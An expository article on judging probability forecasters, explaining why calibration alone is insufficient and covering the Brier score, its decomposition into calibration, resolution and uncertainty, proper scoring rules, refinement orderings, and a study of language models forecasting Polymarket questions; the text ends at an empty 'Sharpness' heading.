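# Why good calibration does not make a good forecaster: refinement, sharpness and the Brier score

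## What does calibration ask of a forecaster, and what does it miss?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that someone assigns to an event before knowing the outcome. Weather forecasters, doctors, economists and people who bet on elections all make such forecasts. They are harder to judge than plain predictions. A single day's weather can't show whether a 30 percent forecast of rain was right or wrong, because the forecast allows for both rain and a dry day. We can therefore judge a forecaster only on a long run of forecasts. One way is to check calibration, which meteorologists call "reliability" and which measures how closely each stated probability matches how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. Another is to apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated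 and still get very different scores.

Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain every morning for 100 days. She says 10 percent on 50 mornings, 30 percent on 40 and 80 percent on 10. The days with the same stated probability make up a *bin*, and she is perfectly calibrated if the share of wet days in each bin matches that probability. Here, that means rain on 5 of the 10-percent days, 12 of the 30-percent days and 8 of the 80-percent days. Listeners can take a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions "at face value", as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) put it in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, without correcting for overconfidence or underconfidence.

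Calibration is usually shown as a curve. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), by the statistician Philip Dawid, describes a graph that plots, for each stated probability of rain, the proportion of days with that forecast on which it actually rained. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, but real records can fall far from it. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by the meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, groups 85 rain forecasts into five bands, from 0–19 percent up to 80–100 percent. Rain followed 7, 10, 29, 40 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. The curve rises, but it rained only half the time when the forecast probability was 80 percent or more. Experienced forecasters can do much better. Dawid cites 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler, who found them well calibrated on the whole.

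### The forecaster who says the same thing every day

In the earlier example, it rained on 25 of the 100 days. A second forecaster, who has looked up only the local records, gives a 25 percent chance of rain every morning. All 100 days fall into one bin, and 25 of them were wet, so he too is perfectly calibrated. His calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal.

The *climatological forecaster* always states the long-run frequency of the event, its base rate. (A real one has to estimate the base rate from past years, so he stays calibrated only while the climate doesn't change.) DeGroot and Fienberg call him "well-calibrated but clearly useless" once we know the base rate. A newcomer to the town who didn't know the base rate would learn it from his first forecast, but would learn nothing more from later ones.

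Whether his forecasts are useful depends on the decision. An insurer who pays a fixed sum for every wet day could use them to set a premium and break even, but they wouldn't help someone planning a picnic. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that you can use calibrated forecasts to estimate how many events will occur but not which ones, and that this is enough only if you care equally about each event.

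Dawid writes in his introduction that experienced weather forecasters are mostly well calibrated, but that this is "not by itself a sufficient condition for their forecasts to be 'good'". His counterexample is someone who "invariably gave the long-term relative frequency of rain" when asked for the chance of it. Still, he notes that calibration "has often been taken to be a minimal desirable property".

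Dawid's 1982 article reports that others have often assumed calibration to be desirable but not sufficient. This is weaker than "necessary but far from sufficient", because "desirable" is weaker than "necessary" and he does not say how far short of sufficient calibration falls. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits the article with more, listing it among those arguing that evaluating forecasters also requires a second concept, refinement. But Dawid set other criteria aside to concentrate "exclusively on the criterion of calibration". His main result was a theorem that a coherent forecaster, one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, expects to be calibrated.

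Brier had gone further three decades earlier. He wrote that good agreement between forecast and observed probabilities is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts ...", because one also needs to know how often the forecaster uses each category. He thought that forecasts in the extreme categories were, in general, the most useful.

### Rain on odd days only

The gap is as wide as it can be in an artificial climate where it always rains on odd days and never on even days. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters there. One forecasts a 100 percent chance of rain on odd days and 0 percent on even days. The other forecasts 50 percent every day. The first is never wrong, so she is calibrated. The second's forecasts all fall in a single bin, and after any even number of days exactly half the days in it were wet. After an odd number he is slightly off (51 wet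 days out of 101, for example), but the error shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Calibration therefore does not distinguish the two forecasters.

The two forecasts lead to different losses for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying it is a loss of 3 units and getting soaked is a loss of 10. A listener who hears "50 percent" every day expects to lose 5 by going without, so he always carries the umbrella and loses 3 a day. A listener with the perfect forecast carries it only on odd days, when it rains, and loses 1.5 a day on average. Even in hindsight, the first listener could not have done better with any other single policy for the 50-percent days. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that this holds generally. People who act on calibrated forecasts end up with no regret of this kind, whatever gains and losses they face, as long as these are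 bounded. That is a good reason to want calibration. But the first listener still loses twice as much as the second, because his forecaster groups together days that call for different decisions.

Dawid returned to the question in *On Individual Risk* (2014), using the same weather but giving the perfect forecaster a crystal ball, and this time he took a position. He starts with *overall* calibration, which compares the average of all the forecasts with the overall share of wet days. He calls it a minimal "sanity check" and says a forecaster who fails it is "clearly doing something wrong", which amounts to saying that it is necessary. He also calls it "a weak requirement". Even a forecaster who says 0 percent on every wet day and 100 percent on every dry one would pass, since her forecasts average 50 percent and it rains half the time.

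Checking bin by bin catches her but not the man who always says 50 percent, and Dawid judges this test "still too weak" as well. So "necessary but far from sufficient" fairly describes his view by 2014, though it is a poor paraphrase of his 1982 sentence.

His remedy is to have someone else choose the days. If that person picks every second day, starting with the first, it rained on all the chosen days. The constant forecaster's average is still 50 percent, so he fails, while the crystal ball passes. A list of dates fixed in advance only exposes patterns tied to the calendar, so in Dawid's strictest version the examiner may pick days using anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as the Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Calibration in this sense is very demanding, because any two sequences of forecasts that achieve it on the same information must come to agree in the long run. Dawid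 (1985) had already announced this result in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, where he called calibration a "natural criterion of empirical validity". That description is compatible with "weak" because it refers to a different test. In ordinary usage, calibration means the bin-by-bin check, which anyone can run from the forecasts and the outcomes alone.

### Scoring each forecast

Brier's own proposal was to score every forecast against what happened. Let p be the stated probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The penalty for that day is (p − y)², and the *Brier score* is the average penalty over the whole record. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong outcome every time. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2, and one has to halve his figures to compare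 them with modern ones.)

In the alternating climate, the perfect forecaster scores 0. The man who says 50 percent is off by 0.5 every day, so he scores 0.5², or 0.25. The Brier score therefore separates two forecasters whom the calibration check could not. It also does so in less extreme cases. Over the 100 days described at the start, the forecaster with three bins scores 0.145 and the climatological forecaster scores 0.1875, though both are perfectly calibrated.

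In a small example of actual forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.095 in modern units. Forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21, and 20 percent every time 0.22. If a forecaster has to give the same probability on every occasion, the observed frequency scores best. The climatological forecaster, who always gives that frequency, is therefore the best of those who cannot tell one day from another, and a natural benchmark for anyone who claims to distinguish between days.

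Brier was also worried about cheating. Forecasters who know how they will be marked may start "hedging" or "playing the system", and report whatever earns the best mark instead of what they believe. With his score this does not pay. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but states p. With probability q it rains and the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it stays dry and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

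q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only reporting the probability they believe minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who believes the chance is 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50 percent, and 0.30 for rounding down to zero. Brier wrote that a forecaster who forecasts only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify it, is "fooling nobody but himself".

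A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. It is *strictly* proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Some plausible formulas are not proper. If a score uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent and reports p expects a loss of 0.30 + 0.4p. That loss is smallest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting no chance of rain. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956.

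The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If it rains after a forecast of 10 percent, the Brier penalty is 0.81, and after a forecast of 1 percent it rises only to 0.98. The logarithmic penalty doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6 (in natural logarithms), and after a forecast of zero it is infinite. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

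### Sorting the days and labelling the bins

The Brier score reflects a difference that calibration misses because, as Foster and Hart explain in the 2022 paper, a forecaster does two jobs at once. She sorts the days into bins, and she labels each bin with a number. Calibration measures only the labels. To show that a forecaster can do one job well and the other badly, they add a third forecaster to the alternating climate, who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days. The forecaster who is always wrong is a useful fourth example.

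| Stated on odd days (all wet) | Stated on even days (all dry) | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | yes | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | no | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | no | 1 |

The 75/25 forecaster is badly calibrated, since it always rains when she says 75 percent and never when she says 25. Her score is still a quarter of the constant forecaster's, so a forecaster can beat a calibrated rival without being calibrated. She separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, but her probabilities are too cautious. The forecaster in the last row also separates them perfectly. Her labels are reversed, so a listener who noticed could do the opposite of what she advised.

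Anyone with the record can repair bad labels after the fact. If it rained on 40 percent of the days when a forecaster said 70, Foster and Hart's correction is to read each 70 as 40, without changing the bins. Correcting tomorrow's forecast takes more care, because the frequency in a bin can drift. Bad sorting can't be repaired this way. The constant forecaster's one label is already correct, and his forecasts don't separate wet days from dry ones. To split his bin, he would have to know something about the weather. In the alternating climate, he would only need to notice that wet and dry days alternate. Foster and Hart also imagine a less regular climate, where rain very probably lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices that pattern can put the days after a first wet day in a separate bin and forecast a 90 percent chance of rain for them.

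## How does the Brier score separate calibration from informativeness?

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, one measuring how well a forecaster labels her bins and the other how well she sorts the days into them. The meteorologist Sanders (1963) showed this in *On Subjective Probability Forecasting*, long before Foster and Hart drew the same distinction. He applied the idea to many short-range forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even beginners could label their bins accurately and beat the climatological forecast, except on events that almost never or almost always happen.

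The split needs one fact from elementary statistics: the average of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. Take a single bin, where the forecaster always stated the probability p, and let f be the share of those days on which it rained. Her error on each day is p − y, where y is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, so her average error is p − f. Since p stays the same throughout the bin, the errors vary exactly as much as the outcomes do. The variance of something that is 1 on a share f of days and 0 on the rest is f(1 − f). Her average penalty in the bin is therefore

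(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

Averaging over all the bins, with each bin counting in proportion to its number of days, gives

Brier score = calibration error + refinement score.

The *calibration error* is the average of (p − f)². It is zero only if every stated probability matches the frequency in its bin. The *refinement score* is the average of f(1 − f), the variance of the outcomes inside the bins. It is zero if each bin holds only wet days or only dry ones, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the days in every bin are wet.

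### Murphy's three terms

Some of the refinement score reflects the climate and not the forecaster, because it is hard to form pure bins in a town where it rains on half the days. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, separated the two influences in 1973. A quick way to reach his result is to put the base rate b in place of p in the formula for a single bin. This gives the climatological forecaster's average penalty on those days, (f − b)² + f(1 − f). Over the whole record his penalty is b(1 − b), the variance of all the outcomes, so

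b(1 − b) = average of (f − b)² + refinement score.

The left-hand side is the *uncertainty*. The average of (f − b)² is the *resolution*, which measures how far the frequencies in the bins lie from the base rate. The refinement score is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, and

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

No forecaster can change the uncertainty, so it matters when we compare people who faced different cases. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who estimate the chance that patients have a disease. One scores 0.13 and the other 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10 percent of the first doctor's patients had the disease, against 45 percent of the second's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 on the first doctor's patients and 0.2475 on the second's, so only the second doctor did better than the base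 rate.

The names in this literature are confusing. Most authors call the calibration error "reliability", so a reliability of zero is the best possible. Sanders used "resolution" for the refinement score, where lower is better, while Murphy used it for the average of (f − b)², where higher is better. Yates calls these "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution". More recent authors often call Murphy's first two terms "miscalibration" and "discrimination". Some still list the whole Brier score as a measure of calibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) does this, although it adds that the score also covers resolution.

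### Four forecasters and a hundred days

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A says 30 percent every day. B says 10 percent on 60 days, 6 of which are wet, and 60 percent on the other 40, 24 of which are wet. C sorts the days into the same two groups as B but exaggerates, saying 0 percent and 80 percent. D also uses these groups but exaggerates further, saying 0 percent and 100 percent.

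| Forecaster | States | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0% or 80% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |
| D | 0% or 100% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

B's bins have frequencies of 0.1 and 0.6, which differ from the base rate by 0.2 and 0.3. Her resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. C and D have the same resolution because they use the same bins. C's labels are off by 0.1 on 60 days and by 0.2 on 40, so his calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.022.

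C beats A, even though A is calibrated and C ruled out rain on six days when it rained. The 75/25 forecaster likewise beat the man who always said 50 percent. D's labels are even worse than C's, and D loses to A. In general, a forecaster beats someone who always forecasts the base rate when her resolution is larger than her calibration error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls such a forecast "useful".

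Labeling B's two bins with their observed frequencies gives a Brier score of 0.15, and any other labels give a worse score. A forecaster must therefore be calibrated to get the best score her sorting allows. But an uncalibrated forecaster can still beat a calibrated one who sorts less well.

Which part matters more depends on the field. According to Yates, Sanders reviewed years of experimental weather forecasts in 1973 and found that calibration error usually made up much the smaller share of the score, so removing it entirely would not have added much skill. Four-day forecasts were worse than next-day forecasts, mostly because the forecasters could not distinguish between the days as well. Yates complained that psychologists nevertheless studied calibration almost exclusively, partly because a curve close to the diagonal "just 'looks right'".

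*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) calculates the three terms from the scores of three sets of forecasts. Here, C's are the forecasts as issued, B's are the same forecasts after recalibration, and A's are the constant base rate. B's can serve as the recalibrated set because replacing C's labels with the observed frequencies gives B's forecasts exactly. The calibration error is the amount by which recalibration would lower C's score, 0.172 − 0.15 = 0.022. The resolution is the difference between A's score and B's, 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06, and the uncertainty is A's score, 0.21. The same subtraction works with other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) had already extended the decomposition beyond the Brier score.

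Siegert's version also shows that someone has to choose the benchmark. He argues that the base rate is often too easy to beat, because anyone can do better by using a trend or a run of similar years. He tested this on forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score related to the Brier score but designed for quantities. When he replaced the long-run climate with a benchmark based on the previous summer's temperature, the forecasts' resolution fell by almost half.

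### Why resolution is no standard by itself

Even if sorting is the harder skill, ranking forecasters by resolution alone would ignore the labels and put a forecaster who is always wrong at the top. With 30 wet days in 100, his resolution would be 0.21, the highest possible, but his calibration error would be 1.

Yates describes a milder case, in which stocks always rise when a market analyst gives them a 20 percent chance of rising and never rise when he gives them 70 percent. Yates thinks a smart investor should prefer him to a well-calibrated analyst and bet against his advice. But an investor who hasn't noticed the pattern will buy the wrong stocks every time. The analyst's Brier score lies between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on how often he uses each number, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50 percent. The Brier score measures the error in the stated probabilities,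 while resolution measures what a listener could learn from the forecasts after working out what they mean.

Resolution is also easy to fake. Suppose A adds a meaningless decimal to his forecasts and says 30.01 percent on the first day, 30.02 on the second, and so on. He never repeats a number, so each bin holds a single day. A single outcome has no variance, so his refinement score is automatically 0 and his resolution rises from 0 to 0.21, even though he knows no more about the weather than before. His Brier score hardly changes, because his calibration error rises by almost as much as his resolution.

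### Estimating the terms from a real record

Honest forecasters have a similar problem when their bins are small. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of the ten days in a bin a 30 percent chance of rain, and the days are independent. It will often rain on two or five of them instead of three. Luck alone makes the expected squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021, about as large as C's whole calibration error. Luck also adds to resolution. Sorting the 100 days at random into ten bins of ten would give an average resolution of about 0.019, nearly a third of B's.

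Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard formulas overstate the calibration error and understate the uncertainty, compared with the values that a very long record would give, and can get the resolution wrong in either direction. They propose a correction that reduces these biases, and prove that no version of the split can remove them altogether.

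Bröcker warned in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the split overstates how well a forecaster would score after recalibration. We calculate the corrected labels from the same days we use to score them, so they fit the random variation in those days as well as the climate. C would have scored 0.15 on these 100 days with B's labels, but should expect a slightly worse score with them on the next 100.

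One remedy is to use wider bins, for example by grouping all forecasts between 30 and 40 percent, but then the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) show that two more terms are needed when a bin contains different forecasts. One is the variance of the forecasts within the bin, which raises the score. The other is twice the covariance between those forecasts and the outcomes, which is subtracted, so a forecaster who says 39 percent on the wetter days and 31 percent on the drier ones gets some credit.

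In the extreme case, all of B's forecasts go into one bin. They average 30 percent, and it rained on 30 percent of the days, so her calibration error and resolution are both zero and the three terms give 0.21 instead of her true score of 0.15. Adding 0.06 for the variance of her forecasts and subtracting 0.12 for the covariance term brings the total back to 0.15. C's forecasts average 32 percent, so using a single bin reduces his calibration error from 0.022 to 0.0004. His forecasts are too low on some days and too high on others, and these errors nearly cancel when averaged over the whole bin.

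Small changes in the bins can also change the calibration curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, took 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger and drew the curve with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three curves look drastically different. Their solution is to set the bins from the data, under the rule that the observed frequency may never fall as the stated probability rises. The method starts with a separate bin for each stated probability. Wherever a bin with a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency than the bin below it, the method merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies are in order. It also gives no credit for resolution to a forecaster who is always wrong, because his observed frequencies fall as his stated probabilities rise and all his days end up in one bin.

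On a short record, reasonable methods can give different estimates of calibration error. Siegert examined 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139. Sorting them into five bins of four to eight each gave a calibration error of 0.022, while fitting a smooth curve to the same forecasts and outcomes gave 0.010. A claim that one forecaster is better calibrated than another by a hundredth of a point therefore needs a long record.

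### Questions with no common base rate

The three-term split makes most sense when all the forecasts concern the same kind of event. In a forecasting tournament, the questions may range from elections to stock indices, and the base rate of "yes" depends on how the organisers worded them. Asking whether a government will survive, rather than whether it will fall, changes the three terms but not the Brier score, since a forecaster who says 10 percent to one would say 90 percent to the other. If someone reworded every question so that the true answer was "yes", the base rate would be 1, the uncertainty and resolution would both be zero, and the entire score would count as calibration error.

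Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, avoid this problem by randomly shuffling the order of each question's possible answers, computing the terms, and averaging them over many shuffles. They tested this method on four forecasting systems from a world politics tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each system gave daily forecasts on 76 questions. The results below use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

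| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.349 |

The terms don't add up exactly to the scores because Merkle and Hartman rounded the forecasts to the nearest tenth before splitting them. System 2 won without having the best calibration or the best resolution. The best-calibrated system came third, and the one with the best resolution came last. The shuffling produces an artificial base rate, and Merkle and Hartman acknowledge that "calibration" and "discrimination" then mean something more general than they do for rain forecasts.

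### Language models on a betting site

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applied the split to six language models' forecasts on 3,000 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each model was given the text of each question and asked for a probability, but could not search for news or see the betting odds. About half the questions were settled by the end of 2024. The rest were settled on or after 30 June 2025, a date meant to fall after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not remember the answers.

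On the later questions, a forecaster who always stated the base rate would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models from Anthropic scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the base rate by a small but statistically clear margin. The larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba scored 0.210, which is not clearly different from the base rate, and the smaller one scored 0.234, which is worse.

Li and colleagues give the three terms for one of the Claude Opus models, without saying which version:

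| Questions settled | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

On the later questions, perfect relabelling would have improved the score by only 0.012. The model's main weakness was that its forecasts did not distinguish well enough between events that happened and events that didn't. Its resolution was less than a sixth of the uncertainty. The model was better calibrated but less informative on these questions than on the older ones, and a calibration curve alone would have shown only the better calibration.

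Li and colleagues list training cutoffs later than 30 June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, so those three may have been trained on some of the answers. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has a listed cutoff of March 2025 and still had the best score, so exposure to the answers is unlikely to explain the whole lead over the base rate. The questions cover nine subjects, from sport to cryptocurrency, so the size of each term depends partly on how Polymarket worded the questions. All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and were given only the question, so their scores do not show what current systems can do, especially with access to the news.

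## When is one calibrated forecaster better than another?

The Brier score ranks any two forecasters, but another proper score may rank them in the opposite order. In *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (1983) and a technical report of the same year, DeGroot and Fienberg showed how to compare calibrated forecasters without first choosing a score. They count one forecaster as at least as good as another if adding random noise to the first's forecasts could produce a record just like the second's.

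### Imitating a forecaster by adding noise

Forecaster B from the hundred days above says 10 percent on 60 days and 60 percent on 40, and she is calibrated. Suppose an imitator hears her forecasts and tosses a coin whenever she says 60 percent. On heads he repeats her forecast, and on tails he groups the day with her 10-percent days. On average, he says 60 percent on 20 days. It rains on 18 of the other 80, 6 from her 10-percent days and 12 from her 60-percent days, so he forecasts 22.5 percent for all 80. His forecasts are calibrated but less informative than B's, because they don't separate 20 of her 60-percent days from her 10-percent days.

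Now suppose that forecaster E, who has never heard of B, is also calibrated and says 22.5 percent on 80 days and 60 percent on 20. The imitator can't predict what E will say on a given day, but in the long run his record has the same statistical properties as hers. B is therefore *at least as refined* as E. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes this as passing one expert's forecasts through a noisy channel.

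To state the definition exactly, let v(x) be the share of days on which B says x, and w(y) the share on which E says y. Let h(y | x) be the probability that the imitator announces y after hearing x. B is at least as refined as E if some choice of h satisfies two equations for every y:

sum over x of h(y | x) v(x) = w(y)

sum over x of h(y | x) x v(x) = y w(y).

The first equation makes the imitator use each number as often as E does. Under the second, it rains on a share y of the days when he says y, so he is calibrated. For y = 22.5 percent, the left-hand sides are 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.18, and 0.18 = 0.225 × 0.8. B is *more refined* than E because both equations hold and the two forecasters do not use the same numbers equally often.

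The climatological forecaster is the least refined, since an imitator can copy him by ignoring the forecasts she hears and announcing the base rate every day. (If forecasts must be multiples of 10 percent and the base rate is 25 percent, the least refined calibrated forecaster says only 20 or 30 percent.) The most refined forecaster says only 0 or 100 percent and is always right. An imitator who hears her forecasts can copy B by saying 60 percent on 80 percent of the wet days and 23 percent of the dry days, and 10 percent on all other days.

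The idea comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments in this way in the early 1950s. An experiment produces an observation whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if a random device can turn its results into the other's without any information about that fact. DeGroot and Fienberg treat the forecast as the observation and rain as the unknown fact. They prove that "at least as refined" and "sufficient" are equivalent for calibrated forecasters. Sufficiency also applies to uncalibrated forecasters, because it does not depend on which probabilities they use as labels. The forecaster who is always wrong is sufficient for everyone else, because an imitator can start by reversing his forecasts.

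This link is why refinement matters in practice. According to DeGroot, someone who can hear only one of two calibrated experts will prefer the more refined one, whatever decision they have to make. A listener with B's forecasts and a coin can make any decision as well as a listener with E's forecasts.

### A test that needs no imitator

Finding a suitable h, or proving that none exists, can be laborious. DeGroot and Fienberg report a simpler test, which DeGroot proved with Eriksson. Let F(s) be the share of days on which a forecaster says s or less, and take the area under F from 0 up to some probability t. If two calibrated forecasters predict the same events, one is at least as refined as the other if and only if her area is at least as large for every t from 0 to 1. Economists call this relation second-degree stochastic dominance.

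Each forecast x below t adds t − x to the area. At t = 40 percent, B's area is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and E's is 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.14. At t = 60 percent, both areas are 0.30. E's area is never larger than B's at any t.

Suppose that getting soaked is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of t. When the forecast x is below t, leaving the umbrella at home saves t − x on average. The area up to t is therefore the average daily saving, compared with always carrying the umbrella, for someone whose threshold is t. A more refined forecaster saves people at least as much, whatever their threshold.

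### Two forecasters whom refinement cannot rank

In many pairs of calibrated forecasters, neither is more refined than the other, so refinement gives only a partial order. In a simple example that Foster and Hart published in June 2026, it rains on half of all days and both forecasters are calibrated. One forecasts a 20 percent chance of rain on half the days and 80 percent on the other half. The other forecasts 0 percent on a fifth of the days, 100 percent on another fifth, and 50 percent on the rest.

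At t = 20 percent, the area is 0 for the 20/80 forecaster and 0.04 for the 0/50/100 forecaster. At 50 percent, it is 0.15 for the 20/80 forecaster and 0.10 for the 0/50/100 forecaster. Neither forecaster is more refined than the other, and their listeners will disagree about which is better. The table shows the average daily loss for three people who each lose 10 units if they get soaked but differ in how much they dislike carrying an umbrella.

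| Loss from carrying | Threshold | Loss with 20/80 forecasts | Loss with 0/50/100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The areas are equal at thresholds of one third and two thirds. People with thresholds between these values do better with the 20/80 forecaster, and people with lower or higher ones do better with the 0/50/100 forecaster. The 0/50/100 forecaster gives a forecast of 50 percent on most days, which doesn't help someone whose threshold is 50 percent. Someone with a threshold of 80 percent leaves the umbrella at home on those days anyway, and benefits from knowing for certain about the others.

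Proper scores also rank this pair differently. The 0/50/100 forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 for the 20/80 forecaster. (Foster and Hart report 0.30 and 0.32 because they count both outcomes, as Brier did.) The 20/80 forecaster does better on the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, with 0.1754 against 0.1757. This score divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and Foster and Hart scale it so that lower is better and a perfect forecaster gets 0.

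That margin is tiny, but it grows in other versions of the spherical score, where the two forecasters' values approach 0.20 and 0.30. These are the shares of days on which each would be wrong if she had to say simply "rain" or "no rain". The choice of score therefore decides the ranking in this example, as Bröcker had thought plausible for cases where neither forecaster is sufficient for the other.

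Usually, neither of two calibrated forecasters is at least as refined as the other. DeGroot's 1987 paper gives an equivalent test for refinement using the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed in a country. Here the curve shows how unequally a forecaster distributes probability over the days. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if her curve never rises above the other's. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, write that Lorenz curves that don't cross are "very rare in practice". They prove that when the curves cross once, a weaker ranking holds for a restricted family of scores. The curves of the 20/80 and 0/50/100 forecasters cross twice, so that result doesn't apply to them.

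### How a score can rank everyone

DeGroot and Fienberg also proved that every proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, as the Brier score does. Let L(f, p) be the average penalty in a bin where the forecaster states p and it rains on a share f of the days. Then

L(f, p) = [L(f, p) − L(f, f)] + L(f, f).

The term in brackets is the extra penalty for stating p instead of the observed frequency f. Under a proper rule it is never negative, and under a strictly proper one it is zero only when p equals f. The last term depends only on how the forecaster sorted the days into bins. Averaging each term over the bins gives the two parts of the score.

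For the Brier score, the terms are (p − f)² and f(1 − f). For the logarithmic score, the calibration term is

f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)),

and the refinement term is −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f), the entropy of the outcomes in the bin. The choice of rule can matter a great deal for uncalibrated forecasters. C beat A on the Brier score, but he loses on the logarithmic score, where ruling out rain on a day when it rains makes his calibration part infinite.

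For calibrated forecasters, only the L(f, f) term of the expected score remains. Under a strictly proper rule, this term is a strictly concave function of f, like f(1 − f). Adding noise to a forecaster's record mixes days from bins with different frequencies. The new bin's frequency is a weighted average of the old ones, and by concavity L(f, f) is higher there than the same weighted average of its values at the old frequencies. Noise therefore makes the expected score worse, and a more refined forecaster scores better than a less refined one under every strictly proper rule.

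A strictly proper rule scores every calibrated forecaster, so apart from ties it ranks even the pairs that refinement leaves unranked. This doesn't contradict the partial order, which contains only the rankings that hold under every proper rule. For the other pairs, which forecaster scores better depends on the shape of the arch.

The shape reflects whose losses count most. Foster and Hart show that every proper score measures the losses of some possible decision-maker, and Delong and Wüthrich describe how to build such scores by adding up the losses of people with different thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The spherical score gives a threshold of 50 percent nearly three times as much weight as one close to 0 or 100, so it ranks the 20/80 forecaster higher. The logarithmic score gives most weight to thresholds near the ends, so it ranks the 0/50/100 forecaster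 well ahead, with a loss of 0.42 compared with 0.50 for the 20/80 forecaster.

Bröcker extended the split to forecasts with more than two outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine. He also showed that a forecaster who is sufficient for another has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. Her total score may still be worse if her labels are bad enough, as with D, who is sufficient for A but has a worse Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg had already defined refinement for several outcomes but could not find an equally simple test for it.

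### Sharpness

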